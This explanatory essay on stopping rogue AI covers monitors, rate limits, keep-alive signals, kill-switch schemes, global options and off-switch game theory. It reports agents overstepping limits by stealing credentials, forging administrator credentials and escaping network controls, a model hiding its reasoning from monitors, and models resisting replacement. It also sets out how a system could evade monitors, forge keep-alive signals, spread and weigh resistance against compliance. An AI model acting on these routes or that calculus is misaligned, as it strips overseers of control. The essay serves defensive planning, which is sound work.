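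The monitoring works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated systems, which examine the agent's actions and its written reasoning (its chain of thought). OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company had similar monitoring before July but did not run it on the tests involved in the incident.

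OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents had been back on the internet for three days by then and wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI refined the monitors for its review with hindsight, so the incident is an easy test of the deployed version if it shares those refinements. OpenAI also claims only that the team would have been alerted, and the June alert didn't stop anything. The new rule should make a pause more likely, but a responder who thinks strange behaviour is normal in a hacking test could still dismiss the alert as a false alarm.

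The monitoring also depends on reasoning that people or software can read. Blumenthal notes that OpenAI described its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable" and reported signs that it concealed its reasoning when it knew it was being monitored. Such concealment would slow detection, however quickly staff respond. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe new vulnerabilities they found in three weeks of stress-testing the monitoring as it stood in July.

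OpenAI has not yet reached its goal of fully automatic shutdown, but it is working on a system that ends a test if the staff it pages do not respond within a short time, and on tools to halt every test of a given type or every agent of a given kind. Its products already have something close to autonomous shutdown. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitoring that automatically stops activity it flags as potentially unauthorised. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue, while a task that another company's software runs through OpenAI's programming interface simply stops. OpenAI accepts that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. These automatic stops act on a single task, so an operator would still need a way to stop the whole model.

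OpenAI repeated the aim in a letter to members of Congress dated 31 August 2026. Rep. Greg Casar's office made the letter public on 2 September in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities" and that the company had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests. The letter didn't include the logs Casar had asked for. Casar replied that OpenAI had also not said how many times its models had gained unauthorised internet access. Without that number, outsiders cannot work out how often the detection step fails.

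### Limits on outgoing data

An operator can also limit outgoing traffic so that a shutdown finishes before the system can send out a complete copy of its weights. If the weights contain S bits and the shutdown takes T seconds, total outgoing traffic must stay below S/T bits per second. For one terabyte of weights and a one-hour shutdown, the limit is a generous 2.2 gigabits per second. But T includes the time to detect the problem. In July, OpenAI's agents had internet access for eleven and a half days before the alert that led to a shutdown. They were looking for test answers, not their own weights, but stopping them from copying a terabyte in that time would have required a limit of about 8 megabits per second, which is slower than every connection in the table.

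Such a limit is practical only where legitimate traffic is small. A server that answers questions in text sends little data to each user, but a busy data centre serves so many users that the total is large. The operator can therefore get more protection from separate limits on each machine and destination, with an alarm on the total, than from one generous limit on the whole data centre.

OpenAI now allows its research systems to contact only a short list of approved destinations. It bars high-risk work from the internet, except through a controlled service that mostly supplies stored copies of pages. Two independent layers of network control enforce this, and separate monitors look for unusual volumes of outgoing data. According to its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI also encrypts saved versions of the model. An agent that copies an encrypted file cannot run it without the key. But the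 operator's servers must decrypt the weights to use them, so an agent with enough control of those servers might obtain a usable copy.

These limits tend to fail where operators make exceptions. In July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet. The agent then went through the package service, which OpenAI allowed to make outside connections because agents needed software. As Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, "An allowed dependency became an Internet path." To rely on a speed limit, an operator has to apply it to every service that can pass data on, including those people don't usually think of as internet connections.

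### Power and network cut-offs outside the system's reach

A network cut-off stops the outgoing copy immediately, and the operator can reverse it if the alarm turns out to be false. The operator could therefore block outgoing traffic as soon as the alert arrives and then take 30 minutes to decide whether to restore it, rather than pausing only after a 30-minute check. In the terabyte example, the agent would copy nothing out during the check, even on the fastest connection. But each false alarm would interrupt work, whereas under OpenAI's rule staff can dismiss it before anything stops.

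The cut-off has to be somewhere the agent cannot interfere with it. During the July incident, agents used stolen cloud credentials to create new entry points that potentially exposed part of OpenAI's internal network to the internet. An agent that can open a network boundary could probably undo a block that staff set through the same cloud account. It is safer to put the block on separate equipment with its own administrator accounts, which staff can operate without going through the network they are trying to cut. Staff with physical access to the equipment can also unplug a cable, which is slow but cannot be reversed with a stolen password.

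OpenAI says it has added controls to prevent research workloads from changing their own network boundaries. But it is harder to keep a cut-off separate than to build it that way. OpenAI's technical report warns that security gaps often arise from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks. For example, an engineer might connect the emergency controls to the ordinary staff login system to save time, and anyone who stole the right staff password could then reach the switch.

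Cutting the power has the same requirement, and it doesn't erase anything the agent saved to disk, including programs it set to run when the machine starts. Unless the operator cleans the machines before switching them on again, the shutdown is only a pause. OpenAI reinstalled the software on the machines it knew to be compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster. A power cut also doesn't shut down an outside base like the one the July agents used, although it stops the model from sending the base instructions.

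### Keep-alive signals

The cut-offs above work only if somebody sends a command and it gets through. With a keep-alive signal, the chip instead stops unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Mark Nitzberg has suggested sending one message a minute. Each valid message resets a timer in the chip, and the chip halts if the timer runs out. The sender signs each message with a secret key, so that the chip can check where it came from, and includes a fresh number, so that nobody can replay an old message.

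With a one-minute timer, the chip stops at most a minute after the last valid message, even if somebody has cut it off from the operator. That is well under the 13 minutes the copy takes, but the minute starts only once somebody has decided to stop sending messages. If a server sends them automatically until a person intervenes, detecting a problem and deciding to act take as long as before. To shorten those steps, the server would have to send messages only while it receives regular evidence that all is well, such as reports from a working monitoring system. OpenAI's plan to end a test when paged staff do not answer applies the same principle to people.

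Missed messages are the obvious weakness. Suppose that one message in a million gets lost at random and that a chip halts after a single loss. At one message a minute, or about 526,000 a year, each chip would halt about once every two years. An operator with 10,000 chips would see about 14 of them halt every day, and on a large training run one halted chip can hold up the rest. Halting only after three missed messages in a row would almost eliminate random halts, and the shutdown would still take only about three minutes. But a ten-minute outage would still halt every chip at once. Operators would then be tempted to lengthen the timer until outages no longer halted their chips, and a timer of several hours would be too slow to stop the AI in time.

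Forgery is more dangerous, since a system that can produce valid keep-alive messages can keep itself running. The July agents did something similar when they stole the key that the package service used to sign credentials and made their own administrator credentials, which the service accepted. An operator should therefore keep the key that signs keep-alive messages on separate hardware that never reveals it, and control who can ask that hardware to sign a message. The timer also has to be part of the chip, or an agent with full control of the machine could switch it off.

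### Chip licences

A chip licence works like a keep-alive signal with a much longer timer. An issuer, such as the chip maker or a regulator, signs a permission that covers a fixed period or amount of computing. The chip tracks its use, and when the permission runs out, the chip stops or becomes too slow to be useful for large models until the issuer supplies a new one. Because the chip doesn't need a constant connection, brief outages are harmless and the scheme can cover data centres that are cut off from the internet.

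The long timer makes a licence a very slow emergency stop. If the issuer refuses to renew a 30-day licence, the chip can keep running for up to 30 days, and for 15 on average if the emergency comes at a random point in the period. A terabyte of weights could be copied out thousands of times before the licence expires. The issuer could try to cancel the licence early, but the chip would have to receive the cancellation, and anyone who wanted to keep the chip running could block the message.

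Licences are more useful when the operator has lost control of its data centre or refuses to shut a system down. Stopping the system may then take weeks, and the issuer can limit that time without entering the building. But whoever controls the building also controls the chips, and may have time to tamper with the part that checks the licence. Anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could license any number of chips, and an issuer that was offline on a common renewal date could accidentally stop a whole industry's computers. Chips sold before the scheme began would not check for a licence, so a copy of the system could keep running on them.

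## Stopping a system that has spread

The controls described so far act on particular computers, so somebody has to know which computers are running the system. If copies are also running on machines that nobody has listed, shutting down the operator's entire data centre stops only part of the system. Defenders can then look for every copy, or disrupt something that all the copies depend on, such as the electricity supply or the internet, without knowing where the copies are.

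### The arithmetic of finding every copy

Suppose that 100 copies are running and that defenders have a 99% chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, the chance of finding all 100 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The same calculation for other numbers gives the chance of finding every copy:

| Copies running | 99% chance of finding each | 99.9% chance of finding each | 99.99% chance of finding each |
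|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

Real copies would not be fully independent, because they share the same weights and a method that recognises one may recognise the rest. In the extreme case, defenders have a 99% chance of finding every copy and a 1% chance of finding none. A 99% chance is far better than 37%, but it depends on the copies looking alike. A system that could disguise each copy differently, or put them on different kinds of machine, would bring the odds closer to those in the table.

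Defenders also don't know how many copies there are, so they can't tell how many they have missed. A method that ecologists use to estimate fish populations can partly solve this problem. Two teams search separately and then compare their lists. If one team finds 80 copies, the other finds 75, and 60 copies are on both lists, the estimated total is 80 × 75 / 60, or 100. Together the teams have found 95 different copies, so about five remain. But the method assumes that every copy is equally easy to find. If a few are much better hidden, both teams will miss them and the estimate will be too low.

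Meanwhile, the copies may be multiplying. In the Anthropic research post *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argue that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. They expect that such a system might be slow, with a doubling time of days. If the number of copies doubles every three days, it takes about 20 days to recover from a search that removes 99% of them. If it doubles every hour, it recovers in less than seven hours. The remaining copies may also be the hardest to find.

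If copies of a system can start new ones without help, missing one copy out of 100 may mean doing the whole search again. Defenders can take their time removing a copy that lacks this capability.

### An electromagnetic pulse

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) looked at three ways of acting against copies of a rogue AI all over the world. He considered an extreme case, in which the AI has spread or is about to spread globally and threatens a catastrophe. He chose options the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice, so he left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. He analysed published research and tested none of the options.

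One option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead detonated in space produces a pulse that induces high voltages in wires on the ground, which can disrupt or destroy attached electronics. The benchmark peak field is 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. The method is attractive because the pulse acts on every computer in the area, including those nobody has listed. It might also destroy the hardware that copies of the system run on, which would eradicate those copies rather than just hinder them.

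However, the area of strong effect is small. A detonation has to be less than about 100 kilometres up to produce the peak field on the ground, and the field then exceeds 75% of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of South Korea. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. They could not all go off at once, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover between pulses. A system that detected the first detonation might use the interval to copy itself somewhere else.

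Nobody knows how much damage even the peak field would do, either. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, so those 500 volts would drop to 50. Vermeer suspects that buildings used for large-scale computing would be particularly well shielded. Laboratories can test individual components, but he concludes that the effects of an attack probably can't be known without setting off a real pulse. Operators can't rehearse a pulse and fix whatever goes wrong, as they can with a power cut in one building.

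Vermeer lists three further assumptions. The United States would need enough suitable warheads and the means to deliver them. Other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating, although the attack would look like a pre-emptive strike. The pulse would also have to harm the AI more than it harmed the people fighting it, who need electricity, computers and telephones too. An AI with shielded robots or backups might recover while its opponents were still without power.

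The pulse is most practical when the authorities know which data centres the copies are in, because they might need only a few detonations. But they could then also cut the power to those buildings, so this is also when they need the pulse least.

### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would try to stop copies from spreading and coordinating. The internet has no central switch, so Vermeer considers three ways of approximating one:

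| Method | Who would have to act | What a capable system might still use |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that traffic follows | Nearly all of the largest carriers, most of them probably outside the United States | Routes through smaller carriers and private networks |
| Shut down the root name servers | The 12 organisations that run the 13 servers | Numerical addresses and stored copies of the records |
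| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Private links, satellites and connections within countries |

Each network on the internet announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. If all the largest carriers withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Making it completely unreachable would probably require all of the roughly 200,000 networks to withdraw theirs. No published list of the largest carriers exists, and monitoring systems at other networks would probably detect the change and automatically reverse or filter it. An attacker could instead target the digital certificates behind a more secure version of the routing system, which depend on five regional registries. But few networks use that version. In a small 2022 survey that Vermeer cites, only 15% of participants had even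 reviewed or tested an early implementation.

Shutting down the name servers would not stop a program that has saved the numerical addresses it needs. These servers support the system that turns a name, such as a website's, into a numerical address, which Vermeer says "is a solution to a human problem". They look like an easier target because nine of the 12 organisations that run the root servers have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But there are nearly 2,000 copies of the root servers around the world. Even if all of them were shut down, most lookups would fail only after about a day, because many other machines keep their own records.

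The physical option is to disconnect the exchange points where networks meet and the undersea cables between continents. More than 1,500 exchange points are active worldwide, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. But traffic is very unevenly distributed, and Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of it, but he expects this to slow the internet rather than halt it.

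A slower internet is less of an obstacle to a small model. A model with nine billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) takes up 4.5 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter. It could cross a 10-megabit-per-second connection in an hour, whereas one terabyte of weights would need nine days. An operator who tested this kind of shutdown against a large model could therefore become far too confident in it.

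Deliberately shutting down the internet would do enormous damage to everyone else. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, recalls that one company's faulty software update in 2024 grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. An internet shutdown would also interfere with financial systems, public safety services and industrial controls for as long as it lasted.

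Even a completely successful internet shutdown would leave every existing copy running. Vermeer writes that halting the routes would "contain, but not eradicate, the rogue AI", and he says much the same of the other two methods. A copy cut off from the internet could still act on any equipment attached to its local network. People would have to find and remove it by some other means, and organise that work without the internet.

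In the terms used for smaller shutdowns, this is a partial intervention. It can still help, because defenders have time to search again if the system cannot start new copies. If a second search also has a 99% chance of finding each copy that the first one missed, the chance of finding all 100 rises from 37% to 99%. The second search would have to work differently from the first, or it would tend to miss the same copies.

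### AI tools that pursue a rogue system

Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI tools against the rogue system. He credits a RAND colleague, Edward Geist, with the concept of "digital vermin", programs that spread from computer to computer and evolve to run on new ones. Vermeer's version would fill those computers with useless calculations, leaving the rogue AI less processing power. This would hinder the rogue AI but not remove it. A "hunter/killer" AI would follow the rogue system onto each machine and delete it.

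Both tools would need advanced hacking skills. Vermeer thinks it reasonable to assume these would be available, since the rogue AI would presumably already have them. The vermin would also have to adapt fast enough to compete with the rogue AI. Ideally they would have a kill switch so that people could get rid of them afterwards, but the rogue AI might discover it and use it against them.

A hunter/killer would have to be strong enough to defeat an adaptable opponent while remaining under human control. Vermeer worries that no tool could do both, because an AI with restrictions on its independence may lose to one without them. But its operators could run the hunter/killer on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from scattered devices and overcome their defences. If ability depends mostly on computing power, this advantage might make up for the restrictions.

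Either tool would fail if it could not get into the machines where the rogue AI was running. Vermeer notes that the vermin would be useless if the rogue AI had already protected those machines against them. The ability to repair software flaws is usually good in an AI system, but it would defeat this option if a rogue AI used it to fix the flaws through which it had entered.

Vermeer considers the AI tools more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but calls them highly speculative. This is a modest recommendation, because he doubts the other two options would work at all. If a hunter/killer got out of control, people would also face a second AI system that had spread across the world's computers, having released it because they had no good way to stop the first.

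He suggests that the options might work better in layers, starting with AI tools, then internet shutdown measures, with the pulse as a last resort. This order makes sense because the tools would need a working internet to spread and working computers to run on. But he warns that even a combination might not be enough. He concludes that governments should coordinate and plan before a crisis so that they can respond quickly at the local and national levels, and that prevention is especially important because the options for stopping a system that has spread are so poor.

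### Measures to prepare in advance

An appendix to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes some of this preparation in its list of emergency measures. The first step is to track down the hardware a rogue AI is running on, for example from its internet address. Watermarks in a model's output, or software that recognises AI-written text, might also help. In the optimistic case, the system has reached only a few data centres, which the authorities can easily locate and shut off. If it has spread over many personal computers, tracking it down could be "effectively impossible".

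The paper finds no technological obstacle to tracking shipments of AI chips through their makers and distributors, but it gives its lowest readiness rating to hardware that reports its own location and to monitoring or restricting consumers' computers. A register of AI chips would therefore help to find a large model but would miss a small one running on a consumer device such as a television.

Other measures would slow the spread. Cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work sites could require identity checks or proof that a customer is human. Security teams could look for software flaws before a rogue AI exploits them, and governments could run publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with one. Slower spread would also make every later search for copies more useful. If the doubling time rose from three days to 30, a search that removed 99% of the copies would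 set the AI back about 200 days instead of 20.

For a system that has already spread beyond data centres, the appendix suggests research into shutting down parts of the electricity grid, electromagnetic weapons and pervasive cyber weapons, without claiming that any of them would work. It also recommends circuit breakers for stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that one failure does not set off others. These would limit the harm while people were still looking for the AI, but would not act on the AI directly.

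### What a spread system still needs

Nobody has had to use any of this so far. The incidents to date support what Vermeer told Hall, that local cut-offs could be enough for them. OpenAI could stop its July agents by shutting down the model on its own servers. Anthropic's models reached the internet through the test environment's own connection rather than a previously unknown software flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), so closing that connection would have cut them off.

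Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could take over "the entire internet" within six to 12 months, using a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reported that several security specialists thought this far-fetched. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, pointed out that an ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked its devices, while an AI swarm also needs models and computing power, which he called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The provider of a commercial model can watch the swarm's activity and cut it off. If the swarm uses a model that anyone can download, somebody still has to pay for the computing.

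Zhou and Freeman offer a possible answer to the second half of that argument, since a system running on hijacked televisions doesn't pay for them. In their tests, a nine-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Small models still made mistakes when combining all the steps of replication, but some larger ones completed the whole process in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to catch up by the end of 2026.

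Outside experts disagreed about how much this proves. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who found the research interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, and thought an AI that could improvise ways into many devices without relying on a central service might be difficult to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's CSET thought the scenario was reasonable to study but cautioned against treating it as a prediction.

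Both sides have a point, because they are partly talking about different systems. A model small enough for cheap devices is hard to find, but it is generally less capable than the largest models. Those models need powerful hardware, which is easier to trace because someone owns it and pays for its electricity. This protection is limited because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites able to run one are, as Colgan and colleagues note, more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. Anthropic's researchers suggest that small models might break into data centres to get more computing power. An operator could then unplug the machines they were running on, if it noticed them.

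Maintenance is a further constraint. The AI in Vermeer's worst case can survive without people to look after its hardware, but a system on hijacked devices depends on owners who pay for the electricity and may update, reset or throw away their devices at any time. If half the infected devices dropped out every month, the system would have to double its remaining copies every month to keep the same number. It could easily do so if its copies doubled every few days, but if it could no longer find new devices to infect, it would lose almost all its copies within a year.

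## How a partial shutdown can provoke resistance

An operator who isn't sure whether a system is dangerous will usually want to try a partial intervention first. But the system can still act afterwards, and it may have less reason to cooperate than before. How much less depends on why it was cooperating.

### Why a system might leave its off switch alone

Most goals are easier for an AI to achieve while it is running than while it is switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

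*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a goal-directed system that would nevertheless let a person switch it off. In the game, a robot considering an action can take it at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims only to do what is good for the human, but it isn't certain what that is.

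Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and that switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the robot waits and the human always chooses correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it was already 90% sure the action was good.

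If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 9(1 − e) − 2e, or 9 − 11e, which is more than 7 only if e is below about 0.18. A robot that thinks its operator is wrong one time in five would therefore bypass the switch for the operator's own good. If the robot is certain that the action is good, waiting is worth only 10(1 − e), so any chance of human error makes it act alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it has to do and the toddler doesn't.

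They also consider a more lifelike kind of error, in which the human is less likely to make a mistake when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty (σ²) favours waiting. A strong opinion either way (a large |μ|) makes waiting less attractive, because the robot expects to lose more when the human overrules it. If the human pressed the switch at random, E[π′] would be zero and only the expected loss would remain, so the robot would have no reason to accept the switch.

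This matters for partial shutdowns because a system may be able to learn from its operator's record. In the example above, a robot that estimates the operator's error rate at 10% values waiting at 7.9 and leaves the switch alone. If a series of mistaken restrictions raises that estimate to 20%, waiting is worth only 6.8 and the robot bypasses the switch. This extends the original game, which covers a single decision. But it suggests that mistaken restrictions could make a system more likely to resist, since each one is evidence that the operator's judgement is poor. Operators could easily overlook this effect.

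Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. The result also depends on the robot having no source of information about the action other than the human. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version in which the robot estimates a person's preferences from what the person communicates. It similarly finds that if the person sometimes errs, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

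The human in the original game also knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the deletion code was written for. If the assistant always asks permission, the average payoff is 1. It can raise this to 1.75 by asking only when the code was written for the new system, because that code could crash the old one. It runs code written for the old system without asking, because that code fails harmlessly on the new one. The assistant therefore sometimes bypasses the person, even though the person always reasons well and both want the same outcome.

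Garber and colleagues also proved that an AI with less information may defer less. An operator who cuts off an AI's data as a precaution could therefore make it more likely to act without deferring. The proof shows only that this can happen, and the game again consists of a single decision.

### When a partial step tips the balance

All of these results assume that the system is trying to do what its operator wants. A last-resort mechanism also has to work on a system that has its own goals and may not care whether the operator's decision is right. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how a partial step might affect such a system.

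Let W be the value of successful resistance, measured by the system's own goals, and p the chance that resistance succeeds. Failure is worth 0. Let C be the value of complying, meaning whatever the system can still expect to achieve if it lets the operator carry on. The system resists if p × W is greater than C. With W set at 100:

| Situation | Chance of success (p) | Value of resisting (p × W) | Value of complying (C) | What the system does |
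|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any intervention | 0.4 | 40 | 60 | Waits |
| After throttling | 0.3 | 30 | 20 | Resists |
| After a decisive cut | 0.02 | 2 | 5 | Does not resist |

Before an intervention, the system could resist with a fair chance of success, but it achieves more by continuing its work. Throttling its computing power makes successful resistance a little less likely but removes most of what it would gain by continuing to work, so resistance can become the better option. A decisive cut leaves it with even less to gain from complying, but almost no chance of resisting successfully.

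Dividing C by W gives the lowest chance of success at which resistance is worthwhile. Throttling lowers that threshold from 60% to 20%, but the actual chance falls only from 40% to 30%. More generally, a step cannot make a waiting system resist if it reduces p by at least the same proportion as C. An operator could use this rule to choose between steps. Revoking a password that an agent doesn't need for its work lowers p and barely affects C. Cutting its working hours by two-thirds while leaving its passwords alone lowers C much more than p.

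The system may also resist because it expects a cut. Suppose it learns that a decisive cut, which would reduce C from 60 to 5, will come with probability q. Complying is then worth 60 − 55q on average. Resisting is still worth 40, because nobody has restricted the system yet, so it resists if q is above about 36%. A warning can therefore provoke resistance just as throttling can, and so can a very mild restriction if the system takes it as a sign that a larger one is coming. This is a reason to complete a decisive cut as soon as possible after deciding on it, and to keep the plan out of anything the system can read.

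Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people and a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with theirs) would each have reason to disable the other permanently, because a side that strikes but leaves its opponent able to recover risks a devastating counterattack. They say that people who disabled such an AI only temporarily should expect a counterattack.

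The system's estimate of p matters more than the true value. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies a standard model of why states fight, in which wars often begin because the two sides disagree about who would win. He expects such disagreements to be especially likely between people and AI, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there has been no such war to learn from. In the table's last row, a system that wrongly put its chances at 10% would resist even after the decisive cut. It would probably fail, but it could do damage by trying.

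The result in the last row holds only if compliance is still worth 5 to the system, perhaps because the operator might restart it later. If compliance were worth nothing, the system would resist even with a 2% chance of success. The cut also has to be nearly complete, since the system would resist if its chance were 6%. Even then, the operator would much rather face an attempt with a 6% chance of success than one with a 30% chance.

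Doing nothing isn't safe either, because the system in the first row is waiting. It will resist without provocation if it becomes capable enough to raise its chance of success above 60%.

The model makes three strong assumptions about the system. It must have goals that outlast its current task, or it would have nothing to protect by resisting. It must be aware of the partial shutdown, but an agent might mistake a deliberate throttle for a slow server, or the reverse. It also needs a way to act, such as a credential that still works. A chatbot that has no tools and starts each conversation afresh probably lacks both lasting goals and a way to act. A long-running agent with a memory and an administrator's password could meet all three conditions.

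There is little direct evidence that partial steps provoke resistance. Models have resisted replacement in simulated tests, but the tests described in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) compared a threat of replacement with no threat. They did not compare a partial step with a decisive one. The closest parallel is a toy simulation in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), in which a supervisor (the "mother") can interrupt a learning agent (the "child"), and the agent can switch her off. The calculations show that the agent should switch her off once the reward for looking after her falls below about 82% of what it earns for itself. In the simulation, agents did so often under some training conditions and almost never under others. This supports the idea that compliance depends on what it is worth to the agent, but the agent is a tiny program and the simulation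 did not test throttling.

### Selection among copies

A series of partial shutdowns can also leave behind systems that are harder to stop without any of them intending to resist. Suppose 1,000 copies of a system are running and ten of them are hard to find. Each sweep removes 90% of the ordinary copies but only 50% of the hard ones. On average, the numbers go like this:

| | Ordinary copies | Hard-to-find copies | Share that are hard to find |
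|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| After one sweep | 99 | 5 | 5% |
| After two sweeps | 9.9 | 2.5 | 20% |
| After three sweeps | 0.99 | 1.25 | 56% |

The defenders have removed 99.8% of the copies, but more than half of the survivors are hard to find. If the survivors multiply back to 1,000 in the same proportions, the next sweep leaves about 323 copies, compared with 104 after the original sweep. The defenders' method has become much less effective, even though no copy has learned anything or tried to hide.

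This selection effect only works if new copies inherit whatever made the old ones hard to find. Copies of one model start with the same weights, so the difference would have to come from something else, such as their instructions, their saved notes or the kind of machine they run on. A copy that survived because its notes told it to use unlisted servers can pass on that advantage by passing on the notes. But if a copy survived only because somebody forgot to list its server, its descendants on other servers would be no harder to find than the rest. Defenders can avoid the selection effect by using a method that removes hard-to-find and easy-to-find copies equally well. On average, three sweeps that each removed 90% of all copies would leave about one in 1,000, and the hard-to-find share would stay at 1%.

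Researchers have seen something similar in much simpler programs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects anecdotes from scientists who study digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a computer. One scientist, Charles Ofria, wanted to prevent his organisms from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

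Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Outside the test, they went back to replicating quickly. He then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half of the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and eliminating any organism as soon as it out-replicated its ancestors.

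These organisms had no goals and could not plan. They passed the test because it eliminated the organisms that failed. The comparison with AI is limited, because digital organisms mutate over many generations and copies of a model ordinarily don't. But developers who repeatedly adjust a model until it passes a shutdown test are selecting in much the same way, and may end up with a model that behaves well only in the test. Ofria's last fix suggests that it helps to watch for the unwanted behaviour where it matters.

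Selection can also defeat a limit on resources. In another anecdote that Lehman and colleagues collected, researchers used an evolutionary program called GenProg to repair faulty software, and limited how much processor time each candidate could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, so they used no processor time and never broke the limit.

### The case for starting gently

A graduated response is a planned series of steps that begins with mild restrictions and ends with a full shutdown. The US House's proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* includes graduated steps, and Vermeer's layered plan for a system that has spread is a graduated response on a global scale. Most alarms may be false, and a mild step taken in response to a false alarm is much less disruptive than a full shutdown, so staff are likely to take it sooner.

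A hypothetical example shows how much sooner an operator can justify throttling than a full shutdown. Suppose a rogue system will do 100 units of harm if nobody intervenes. A full shutdown prevents all of it but causes 10 units of harm through lost work, whether or not the alarm is real. Throttling prevents half of the harm and causes 1 unit. The full shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance that the alarm is real is above 10%, while throttling is worthwhile above 2% and remains the better choice until the chance reaches 18%. An operator who could only shut the system down fully would have to ignore every alarm with less than a 10% chance of being real, including some that are real.

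This calculation assumes that the system doesn't respond to being throttled. Suppose instead that throttling a rogue system might provoke it to resist, that resistance would succeed 30% of the time, and that success would do an extra 1,000 units of harm. If the chance of provoking resistance is more than one in six, throttling does more harm than good, however sure the operator is that the alarm is real. But if resistance would succeed less than 5% of the time, throttling prevents more harm than it causes, even if it always provokes resistance.

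A graduated response is easiest to justify for systems that have little chance of resisting successfully, and it becomes harder to justify as systems become more capable. An operator can reasonably throttle a customer-service chatbot at the first sign of trouble, but doing the same to an agent that can exploit software flaws and rent its own servers might be a serious mistake.

Partial steps also have a simpler weakness, which is that they may only delay the agents. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the company rebuilt the package service and revoked the agents' credentials, but the agents were back on the internet within three days. This is weak evidence that partial steps provoke resistance, because the agents were looking for test answers both before and after the step.

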